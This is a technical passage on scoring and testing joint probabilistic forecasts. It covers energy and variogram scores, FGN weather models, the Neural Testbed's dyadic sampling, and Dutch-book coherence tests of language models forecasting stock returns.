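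The energy score is the version for whole vectors. It replaces the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two complete scenarios:

$$\text{ES} = E\lVert X-y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Gneiting and Raftery show that both scores are strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean. But the sum of the CRPS over many places is proper, not strictly proper, for the joint forecast, for the same reason that state-by-state Brier scores could not distinguish forecasts A and B.

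The variogram score compares differences between pairs of places:

$$\text{VS} = \sum_{i<j}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p - E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

Forecasters often set p to 0.5. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that the score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the average size of these differences. A forecast that is ten degrees too warm everywhere gets the same variogram score as it would without that error.

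### Small ensembles and fair scores

In practice, the averages in the CRPS come from N scenarios. If the second term averages over all N² pairs, N of them pair a scenario with itself, at a distance of zero. These zeros lower the average, so the forecast gets too little credit for its spread and the score rewards overconfidence, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes.

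The effect can be large. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the forecaster draws N scenarios from a normal distribution with the right mean and standard deviation s. The expected score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}(1+s^2)} - \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

It is lowest at s = 0.83 for ten scenarios and at s = 0.38 for two, although the honest value is 1.

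The "fair" CRPS averages only over the N(N − 1) pairs of different scenarios, which removes the bias for any N of at least 2 if the scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. But if all scenarios but one match the outcome exactly, the last one can be anywhere without changing the score, because both terms grow by the same amount. According to *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), some developers mix the fair and unfair versions for this reason.

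The same correction works for the energy score. For each pair, the sample version of the variogram score is also too high on average, by the variance of |X_i − X_j|^p divided by N. Small-sample bias can also favour underconfidence. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that a log score based on a normal curve fitted to a small ensemble favours ensembles that are too wide.

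### A dispute about wrong correlations

A bad forecast may do nearly as well as a good one even under a strictly proper score. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, considered forecasts of normally distributed variables with the right means and variances but the wrong correlations. If two variables are perfectly correlated and the forecast treats them as independent, its expected energy score is only 7.4% worse than the perfect forecast's. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast has 0.4, the penalty is below 2%. The largest possible penalty rises with the number of variables but is still under 15% for 300 variables. But a badly misplaced mean can make the score several times worse.

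Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed the variogram score as a remedy. In their simulations, it was much more sensitive to wrong correlations, and a case study of wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado gave similar results.

*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) objects that the percentage change in a score is a poor measure of its ability to tell forecasts apart. A score is useful if the gap between two forecasts' scores is large compared with how much that gap varies from case to case, and the percentage change does not measure that variation.

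In the three-state example, each outcome is yes or no, so |X_i − X_j| is 1 if two states go different ways and 0 otherwise. The value of p therefore makes no difference, and the variogram score becomes a Brier score on whether the two states differ. Forecast A, which treats the states as independent, gives a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 that they differ. Forecast B, which includes the shared mood, gives 2 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 0.30. If B is true, A's expected score per pair is 0.3 × 0.52² + 0.7 × 0.48² = 0.242, and B's is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. For the energy score, the distance between two maps is the square root of the number of states on which they differ.

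The table assumes that B is true. Its last column gives the number of elections needed for B's expected total lead to reach two standard deviations.

| Score | A's expected score | B's expected score | A is worse by | Elections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score on the whole map | −2.02 | −1.84 | 10% | 44 |
| Energy score | 0.541 | 0.523 | 3% | 52 |
| Variogram score, per pair | 0.242 | 0.210 | 15% | 55 |

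By percentage, the variogram score looks more than four times as sensitive as the energy score, but telling A from B takes slightly more elections with it. The objection is therefore right in this case, though an example with three states can't show whether it holds for forecasts with thousands of variables.

The variogram score also misses some differences between forecasts of election maps. If you swap the winner and loser in every map of forecast B, the party's chance in each state drops from 0.6 to 0.4, but the score stays the same. The score can't distinguish forecasts that give the same probabilities for every state and every pair of states, even though their chances of a three-state sweep can range from 0.30 to 0.45. The energy score can distinguish them, given enough elections. When forecasts cover many places, barely correlated pairs add mostly noise to the variogram score. *STIPP*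 (2026), which forecasts weather at stations in the French Alps, therefore computes it only within small groups of neighbouring stations.

### FGN: a joint forecast from training on single places

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN (functional generative network), a Google DeepMind model that avoids a problem with training on a score that ignores the links between places. Such training should produce a model that represents those links poorly.

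FGN takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and produces the state six hours later. It then feeds its output back in and repeats until it reaches fifteen days. Each state contains about 87 million numbers, including temperature, wind and humidity at many heights on a quarter-degree global grid. All the randomness in a step comes from 32 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Layers throughout the network use these numbers to rescale its internal signals by the same rule at every location. Drawing new numbers gives a new scenario.

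In training, FGN generates two scenarios for each example from past weather. The developers compute the fair CRPS separately for each variable at each place and height, then take a weighted average, so no part of the score compares one place with another.

A simplified version shows what such training can and can't determine. Suppose the forecast at place i is

$$X_i = m_i + a_i \cdot z,$$

where z is the list of 32 random numbers and a_i is a list of 32 weights. The standard deviation at place i is the length of a_i. The correlation between two places is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

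$$\operatorname{Corr}(X_i, X_j) = \frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a_j\rVert}.$$

The CRPS constrains the lengths of the vectors a_i but not the angles between them. Reversing the sign of a_i at every second grid point would make neighbours always move in opposite directions, but it would not change the score at any individual point.

The network's design makes such a pattern hard to produce. It uses one set of weights for the whole globe and passes information between neighbouring places, so places with similar weather tend to respond to the noise in similar ways. Alet and colleagues suggest that with so little randomness available, the easiest way to fit all the single places at once is to model how they depend on each other. They present this as speculation and acknowledge that training on single places doesn't guarantee that the model learns these links. A separate model for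 each place could have a perfect CRPS everywhere with no links between places.

### FGN against GenCast

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind system that was the best available at the time. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step until it looks like a weather state. It is trained to model the joint distribution of the next state directly. The comparison covered all of 2023, and each system produced 56 scenarios per forecast.

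To test the links between places, the team took the average or maximum of each sampled forecast over regions 120 to 3,828 kilometres across and computed the CRPS of the result. The spread of a regional average depends on the covariances between its places, just as the spread of a party's seat total depends on the covariances between districts. To test the links between variables, they computed wind speed from its two components, and the difference in geopotential (a measure of the height at which a given pressure occurs) between two pressure levels.

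| Quantity scored | FGN's average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single places | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed | 4.8% |
| Geopotential difference | 7.8% |

FGN's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were also roughly as accurate as GenCast's two-day forecasts.

Some of these gains come from more accurate forecasts for single places, which also improve regional averages, rather than from better links. FGN also had the advantage of combining four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. The team therefore trained a single network of GenCast's size, with GenCast's twelve-hour step and no training on longer runs. This network still beat GenCast on more than 90% of single-place targets, by 2.7% on average, and generally did better on the pooled and derived quantities too. This is good evidence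 that training on single places can match explicit joint training, at least on these tests.

The 56 scenarios consisted of 14 from each of the four networks, so they were not independent draws, and the fair CRPS was not valid for them. The team had to use the unadjusted CRPS for the evaluation, even though it had trained each network with the fair version.

### Artifacts in the 2026 models

Google's WeatherNext 2 is built on FGN. WeatherNext 3, from September 2026, keeps FGN's shared noise and its training on single places, but uses finer grids and takes in satellite images. It improves on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5% for most forecasts of the upper atmosphere. When Rasp and colleagues pooled WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts over larger and larger areas, its skill did not systematically decline.

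Individual scenarios still have visible faults, which Rasp and colleagues blame on the training. They write that scoring each point separately lets the model "cheat" on the covariances to do better at single points. The rain maps show hexagonal patterns that match the mesh inside the network. FGN had similar honeycomb patterns, which Alet and colleagues thought might come from having too few random numbers.

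The temperature forecasts for weather stations have a more serious problem. Each scenario tends to be too warm or too cold across the entire globe, and the error jumps every six hours, when the model draws new noise. This has little effect on the median and other quantiles at any one place, so the forecast chance of a hot afternoon in Madrid can still be accurate. But the scenarios would link heat in Madrid to heat in Tokyo for no physical reason, and the jumps could distort the chance that a frost lasts all night. An energy or variogram score computed for one moment at a time would miss those jumps. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), which uses both scores on another AI ensemble, points out this limitation of the scores.

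*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a regional model for the United States. It compared a diffusion ensemble with one trained like FGN, using 32 shared random numbers and two scenarios at a time. The FGN-style ensemble had a more realistic spread for most variables, while the diffusion model produced sharper and more coherent storms. Both were overconfident about heavy rain. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* proposes a remedy within CRPS training, which is to add a second CRPS term for the waves, from continent-sized to local, that make up a weather map. Each wave involves many places at once, so this term does depend on the links between them.

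### Eight tide gauges

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, report a more basic failure. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, two to twelve weeks ahead. They tested it on 184 starting dates, drawing 500 scenarios for each. The baseline was random draws from the same calendar week in past years.

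On average across the gauges, the model's CRPS was better than the baseline's at all four lead times, but its variogram score was worse at all four. Its energy score was better at short lead times and not significantly different at long ones, so that score gave little sign of a problem.

Howard and Barnes isolated the effect of the correlations between gauges by shuffling the scenarios separately at each gauge, which destroys the correlations but leaves each gauge's forecast unchanged. The shuffle affected the model's energy score hardly more than the baseline's, but it made the model's variogram score much worse. The model had therefore learned something about the correlations, but not enough to beat random past weeks.

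That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because past weeks contain the true average correlations. The gauges at Atlantic City and the Battery in New York have a correlation of 0.98, and this pair had by far the largest deficit. If the two gauges are equally variable, the difference between them has a standard deviation only a fifth as large as either gauge's. A small error in the forecast for one gauge can then spoil the forecast of the difference, so wrong correlations aren't the only possible cause of a poor variogram score.

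To see whether more data would fix the problem, Howard and Barnes repeated the test on Lorenz-96, a set of equations that mimics the atmosphere with forty variables in a ring. They trained on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data. For forecasts five days ahead, the variogram skill stayed below the CRPS skill throughout. At the largest training size and with matched spread, the ratio of variogram skill to CRPS skill was 0.75 for the diffusion model and 0.91 for an ensemble that ran the equations from slightly different starting points. But that ensemble used the exact equations that had generated the data, which no real weather model can do.

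These experiments did not include FGN, whose design is very different from that of the small network used for the tide gauges. Alet and colleagues used pooled forecasts, derived quantities and the strength of weather patterns of different sizes to test the links between outcomes in FGN's forecasts. A variogram score with the shuffle test would show more directly how much of FGN's advantage comes from those links.

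### Why the method may not work for elections or markets

The national swing in the House election model of Ebanks, Katz and King is also shared noise. They decided in advance that it moves every district in the same direction, whereas FGN's design and data determine which way its noise moves each part of the forecast.

Both are unusually helpful for weather, because the same physics applies everywhere, so it makes sense to use the same weights everywhere, and the grid determines which places are neighbours. A list containing a Senate race, an interest-rate decision and a ceasefire has no such grid. FGN also trained on about four decades of global weather at six-hour intervals, roughly 57,000 states, while Ebanks and colleagues had 27 House elections to test against. With so few examples, a network could fit each outcome's probability and still link the outcomes arbitrarily.

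Yes/no events also remove the network's need for shared noise. FGN must output a definite temperature, so the shared noise is its only way to express uncertainty about the next step. A network that forecasts an election can output a probability for each state, such as 0.6. If training scores each probability separately, noise that moves a probability away from its best value only worsens the score, so the network learns to ignore the noise. If the developers forced the network to output definite winners instead, the shared noise would link the states. But in a state with even odds, swapping the winner in every sample would leave every single-state score unchanged while turning that state's positive correlations with other states negative.

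## Neural networks tested on many predictions at once

Suppose you know that one coin is fair, while a second has an unknown bias that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For both coins, the next toss has a 0.5 chance of landing heads. But ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1024 with the fair coin and 1/11 with the other. With the unknown coin, one head raises the chance of a second to 2/3, two heads raise the chance of a third to 3/4, and so on:

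$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \dots \times \tfrac{10}{11} = \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

The tosses are independent given the bias, just as the states in forecast B are independent given the national mood. The tosses are linked only because the forecaster doesn't know the bias. A joint forecast therefore shows that there is something to learn about the second coin, while the single probability of 0.5 does not.

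Knowing how outcomes are linked can change which decision is best. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a player who wants as many heads as possible and picks one of two coins before each toss. One coin is fair, and the other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The best plan is to toss the second coin once, keep it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten tosses this gives 7.25 heads on average, against 5 for the fair coin alone. A player who treats all tosses as independent expects half of them to land heads with either coin, and so has no reason to try the second.

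DeepMind's Neural Testbed was the first systematic test of whether neural networks that classify single inputs equally well also do equally well on joint predictions. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, 2020) had already benchmarked predicted correlations for regression, where the answer is a number instead of a class.

### Data from random networks

Real data sets don't come with true probabilities, so Osband and colleagues generated their own data. They created a small neural network with random weights that gives each point in the plane a probability of being labelled 1 rather than 0. They sampled between 1 and 1,000 labelled points from it, at three levels of noise, and trained each method on them. Then they tested the method on new points, singly or in blocks of ten.

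The loss is the average of ln(p/p̂), where p is the probability the random network gives a block's labels and p̂ is the probability the tested method gives them. This ranks methods in the same order as the log score, except that lower is better.

Most of the methods represent uncertainty as a collection of plausible networks. To get the joint probability of a block, the testbed multiplies the single probabilities within each network and then averages over M sampled networks:

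$$\hat p(y_1,\dots,y_{10}) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{10} p_m(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Each sampled network has the same role as the mood in forecast B. A single plain network has nothing to average over, so its joint forecast always treats the labels as independent.

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off random units, and Bayes by backprop learns a probability distribution for every weight. Stochastic gradient MCMC takes a long random walk through possible weights and saves networks along the way. With unlimited computing, it would approach the exact Bayesian answer. "Ensemble+" adds an untrained random network, called a prior function, to each member of an ensemble. A hypermodel generates a network's weights from a few random numbers and also includes a prior function.

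### Ties on single points, gaps on blocks of ten

| Method | Loss on single points | Loss on blocks of ten | Block loss compared with plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.129 | 1.367 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 | −1% |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 | −1% |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 | +1% |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 | −19% |
| Ensemble+ | 0.129 | 1.015 | −26% |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 | −31% |

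All seven methods classified 79 to 80% of points correctly, and none was significantly better than the plain network on single points. On blocks of ten points, three methods were clearly better than the plain network, but these did not include ensembles or dropout, two of the most popular ways to estimate a network's uncertainty.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much each method gained from links between labels. Without links, the loss on a block of ten should be ten times the loss on a single point. For the plain network that would be 1.29, so the gap from the reported 1.37 gives a rough idea of the sampling error. For ensemble+ and MCMC, the block loss was about 0.27 below ten times the single-point loss. MCMC's lead over ensemble+ therefore seems to come from better single-point predictions, and MCMC needed orders of magnitude more computing.

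Plots of individual ensemble members suggest why prior functions help. Members of the ordinary ensemble learn similar boundaries between the two classes even where there is no data, while members of ensemble+ learn different ones there.

But ensemble+ had the advantage of starting with the right assumptions about what the true network might look like, because Osband and colleagues drew its prior functions from the same process that generated the data. They later tested the tuned methods on data from networks with other widths and activation functions. The joint scores stayed highly correlated across these variants, while the single-point scores sometimes reversed. The result therefore depends less on a perfect match between the prior and the data, although every variant was still a small random network.

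### From joint scores to decisions

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which single probabilities lead to a bad choice. A service recommends two films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. Half of users are almost certain to like film 1 and dislike film 2, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Films 3 and 4 each appeal to 73% of one type of user and 50% of the other. Judged separately, films 3 and 4 are the best choices, because the user has a 62% chance of liking each, compared with 50% for film 1 or film 2. But there is a 13.5% chance that the user likes neither film 3 nor film 4, while the user will almost certainly like either film 1 or film 2.

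Wen and colleagues also prove a general guarantee. Suppose a decision's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the labels of one block. Let d be the expected gap in log score between the forecast used and the best possible forecast from the same data. Then choosing the action that looks best under the forecast costs at most

$$\sqrt{2d}$$

in expected reward. The proof starts from the total variation distance between the two forecasts, which limits the error in any action's expected reward. In the worst case, the forecast overrates the chosen action and underrates the best one by that much. The loss is then at most twice the distance, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the distance is at most √(d/2).

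This guarantee is weak with the testbed's numbers. Since MCMC reached a block loss of 0.947, d is at least 0.42 for the plain network and 0.07 for ensemble+. The guaranteed limits on the lost reward are no tighter than 0.92 and 0.37, respectively.

The experimental evidence comes from a larger version of the coin game. The player has 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, and a random network determines how likely each action is to pay off. In a procedure called Thompson sampling, the player samples one network from its current beliefs at every step, takes the action that looks best under that network and learns from the result. Over 50,000 steps, methods that scored better on blocks of ten lost much less reward relative to always taking the best action. Scores on single points did not correlate significantly with this loss.

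The correlation is based on only six methods because MCMC was too slow to include. Four of the six have almost the same block loss, and the two that do better both use prior functions. So the experiment is good evidence that prior functions help with exploration, but weaker evidence that a small difference in joint score predicts a difference in decisions.

### Why random blocks stop working

The original testbed used points in a plane, where ten random points are often close enough for one point's label to be informative about another's. In higher dimensions, random points are rarely close enough. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. If you pick a coin at random for each toss, one toss is informative about another only when both tosses use the same coin.

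With 1,000 coins, a block of ten tosses uses some coin more than once only 4.4% of the time. The correct joint forecast then beats a forecast of independent fair tosses by just 0.0025 in expected log score. If all ten tosses used one coin, the difference would be 1.08.

The same problem arises when inputs are described by many numbers, even though such inputs almost never repeat exactly. In logistic regression, the log-odds of a label are a weighted sum of the D numbers that describe the input. If the weights are independent and equally uncertain, the correlation between the log-odds at two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the simplified version of FGN. For inputs in random directions, this correlation is typically about 1/√D in size, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions.

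In their logistic regression test, Osband and colleagues compared the ideal forecaster with one that always answers 0.5. In five or more dimensions, the two losses differed by less than a factor of two, even on random blocks of 10,000 inputs. Part of the difficulty may be computational, because almost every sampled network gives 10,000 labels together a tiny probability, so the average depends on the few networks that happen to fit.

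Dyadic sampling avoids the need for huge blocks. The tester draws two inputs at random and fills a block of ten by repeatedly choosing one of the two, drawing a new label for each copy. In the bag-of-coins example, this raises the correct forecast's expected lead from 0.0025 to about 0.77, and the lead no longer shrinks as the number of coins grows.

A simpler test that repeats only one input would not expose a forecaster who wrongly believes that all coins share a single unknown bias. That forecaster would get a perfect score but be useless for choosing between coins. With two inputs, the false link lowers the score. The test can still miss links that appear only among three or more inputs, just as the probabilities for every pair of states do not determine the chance of a three-state sweep. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do very well on dyadic blocks and very badly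 on large random ones.

In 100 dimensions, scoring the methods on random blocks of ten points ranked them no differently from scoring them on single points. Scoring on dyadic blocks separated them clearly, in much the same order as in two dimensions. The team then tested the methods on ten real data sets, including handwritten digits, small photographs and wine ratings. After tuning, the methods again tied on single predictions and differed widely on dyadic blocks. Their joint scores on real data correlated at 0.94 with those on the testbed.

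### Noise that training cannot remove

Training on one label at a time teaches a network that outputs probabilities to ignore shared noise. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, get around this with a small add-on called an epinet. The output for input x is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^L(x,z) + \sigma^P(x,z),$$

where z is a list of random numbers shared by the whole block. The first term is an ordinary network, the second is trainable, and the third is a fixed random network. Near the training data, the trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part. Elsewhere it has no reason to, so the predictions still vary with z and the joint forecast contains links. As with FGN, the network's design largely determines what those links are.

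On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an image classifier with an epinet had a much better joint log-loss on dyadic blocks than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, even though it had fewer parameters than two of those classifiers combined. Adding the epinet hardly changed the classifier's predictions for single images.

Real images make the dyadic test easier in one respect, because each test image has one recorded label, which all its copies in a block share. Suppose a classifier gives probability 0.5 to the correct label of each of two images, and a block contains five copies of each image. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 1/1024. A forecaster who knows that copies share a label, but not how different images are related, would give the block 1/4. Some of the reported gaps on real data may come from knowing that copies share a label.

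### Few tests on language models

These results date from 2021 and 2022, and little published work has since applied the test to language models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used it on reward models, which predict which of two chatbot responses a person will prefer. One reward model had a single small network on top of Google's Gemini Nano, and another had an ensemble of ten. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the two had similar losses on single choices, but the ensemble had a much lower dyadic loss.

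The ensemble also helped to decide which responses to show next. One strategy sampled two networks from it and showed the response each rated highest. This strategy needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that random selection reached after 30,000. A second strategy used the same kind of ensemble but showed the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. It later fell far behind, so a good joint forecast was not enough on its own. A larger model simulated all the human choices.

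The successor study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), uses an ensemble of 100 small networks on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A model trained this way on fewer than 20,000 simulated choices matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. But the study measures success by how often the trained model's responses win, not by joint log-loss, and some of the gain comes from updating the model continuously.

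Both studies concern an added component that predicts people's choices, not the probabilities that a language model gives for events in the world. *JoLT* (2025) comes closer by having a language model predict several entries in a table row, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplying the probabilities to get a joint log-loss. The result depends on the order of the entries, a fault Wu and Xiao also found in Jev.

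Newer evidence also suggests that joint predictions are useful in sequence models, which predict each item from those before it, as language models do. In *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025), simulating a long series of outcomes led to better decisions than predicting only the next outcome, both in bandit problems like the coin game and in choosing which data to label. Dyadic blocks of ten are also still used outside language modelling, for example in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025).

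Dyadic sampling does not transfer directly to forecasts of elections or other one-off events. Unlike a coin, which can give a new result on every toss, a Senate race has only one result, so repeating it in a block would mostly test whether the forecaster knows that copies of the same race have the same result. A tester would instead have to build each block from different events that are probably linked, such as races in neighbouring states, and would need many blocks whose outcomes did not all depend on the same national swing.

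## Language models asked about stock returns one event at a time

Log scores on blocks of events require many outcomes, which one-off events rarely provide. Coherence can be tested before any outcome is known, because the questioner knows how the events are logically related and can check the answers against each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen language models this way. They asked for the probabilities of various stock returns, one event per conversation, and measured incoherence as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at those probabilities.

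### Bets that win whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money in every possible outcome. You can look for one by treating each stated probability as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, and assuming that the forecaster will buy or sell at that price. If you could sell the Kalshi combo at its quoted price of 80 cents, you could make a Dutch book by also buying a contract on its less likely event for 14 cents. You would keep at least 66 cents, because the combo pays only if the event contract pays too.

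Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no set of bets that wins in every outcome. If the probabilities come from one joint distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no set of bets can win in every outcome.

For the other direction, we can treat each complete outcome as a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the rest. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, which form a solid shape with flat sides. If a forecast lies outside the shape, a plane separates it from the shape, and the plane's coefficients are the stakes of a winning set of bets.

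The theorem works in both directions, so answers that pass the full test cannot fail any other test of coherence (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

### The largest guaranteed profit

A linear program finds the best Dutch book. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, let p_i be the stated probability of event i, and let b_i be the number of contracts bought on it, with negative numbers for contracts sold. Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the arbitrage profit, is

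$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The inner minimum is the profit in the worst outcome. The limit on the total number of contracts keeps the answer finite, because doubling every bet would double the profit.

The same number is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast. Suppose an opponent of the gambler may choose any joint distribution π for the outcome. The gambler's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under π, which earns exactly that gap on average. The opponent therefore picks the π that makes the largest gap as small as possible:

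$$\min_\pi\;\max_i\;\Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\pi_j-p_i\Big|.$$

The minimax theorem guarantees that the two expressions are equal.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, and 0.8167 to the return falling in either range. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a gambler can profit by buying a third of a contract on each range and selling a third of a contract on the combined range. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. The payouts always cancel, so the gambler keeps 0.0111. The smallest changes that would make the three answers coherent are to raise the first two by 0.0111 each and lower the third by the same amount.

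### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each, making 100 "stock-days". The models saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not its name. The next day's return could fall into one of four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These bins can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. A model might be asked for the chance of a return below −1 in one session and of at least −1 in another, without seeing its earlier answer.

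Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released just before the sample period, so it could not have learned the returns in training. It produced 345,500 of the 365,100 answers. The other fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered only the basic questions, once each.

GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, so on average they were about 0.2 percentage points from the nearest coherent forecast. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits of this size, because the models reported four decimal places, which limits its effect to 0.00005.

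This was the best of the fifteen results. The worst was 0.199, from Mistral Small 3.2. To make that model's fourteen answers coherent, you would typically have to move at least one of them by 20 percentage points.

### Large differences in coherence, small ones in accuracy

The arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100, but the models' average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence, but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy.

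The Brier scores fall in a narrow range mainly because next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that even the best possible forecast scores poorly. If the scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew this would average about 0.205 on the fourteen events, and one who always answered 0.5 would get 0.25. This unpredictability doesn't set a minimum for the arbitrage profit, so that measure was bound to separate the models more sharply.

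The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of that agreement is mathematically necessary. If you give an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.6 each, your two Brier scores add up to 0.52 whichever happens, which is worse than the 0.50 you would get by giving each 0.5. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends a known theorem that generalizes this. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured by straight-line distance, improves the total Brier score by at least the square of that distance, whatever happens. For fourteen answers with an arbitrage profit of 0.2, the gain is at least 0.003 per event, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models.

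The training data for some newer models may also have included the returns, which would improve their Brier scores. If a model had memorised the returns perfectly, its arbitrage profit would be zero.

### Linking two stocks or several days

Andrews and Sarkar next showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and added questions about each of the sixteen combinations of bins, such as both returns falling below −1. This raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the profit in the basic test. Questions linking the returns on two, three or four successive days also raised the profit.

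Some increase was likely, because adding questions to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions, each with the four single-bin questions for one stock and four questions about combinations of the two stocks. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations covered one bin completely, so their probabilities had to add up to that bin's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different bin, and its probability only had to be no higher than that bin's. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days found a difference of 0.0021.

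This is good evidence that logical links expose more incoherence, but not that the model reasons worse about linked events. A forecaster who made random errors of the same size in every answer would also do worse on the linked sets, because an exact sum is easier to violate than an upper limit.

### Headlines, coffee and a phone battery

The wording of a question can affect coherence more than the number of links does. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen into each bin made its answers more coherent. But when Andrews and Sarkar told it to count those frequencies itself, use them as a starting point and then apply judgment, its answers became much less coherent. Naming the company raised the arbitrage profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

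Most irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest effects, up to about ten times the normal profit, occurred when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%".

A small shift towards 70% would produce an effect this large. If the model moved every answer a twentieth of the way towards 0.7, its probabilities for the four bins would add up to 1.09. Selling a quarter of a contract on each bin would then earn 0.0225, about eleven times the normal profit. The remark about coffee contains no number, so it must affect the answers in some other way.

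Dragonevskiy offers a more general explanation for the effect of context. Suppose half the writers of a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. Let ρ measure how strongly style goes with opinion. A perfect predictor of text would give the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 when a question is in the first group's style and (1 − ρ)/2 when it is in the second's. If ρ is 0.2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. More training data would not remove this difference, because each answer correctly predicts what people who use that style write. The theorem covers only pure text prediction, and chatbots go through further training that may weaken or strengthen the effect.

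GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence, and averaging the five answers helped only modestly.

### Separate chats and a single chat

Asking GPT-OSS-120B all fourteen questions in one prompt almost eliminated the arbitrage profit. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced the profit, but asking together about two events that were more loosely related logically increased it.

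Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about world events, most of them from the benchmark ForecastBench. They tested three models on thirty sets of questions, ten for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When the questions in a set were asked in separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets testing it. When they were asked in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the thirty sets and Gemma 4 31B in one.

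In separate chats, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September, and an 88% chance that it would not.

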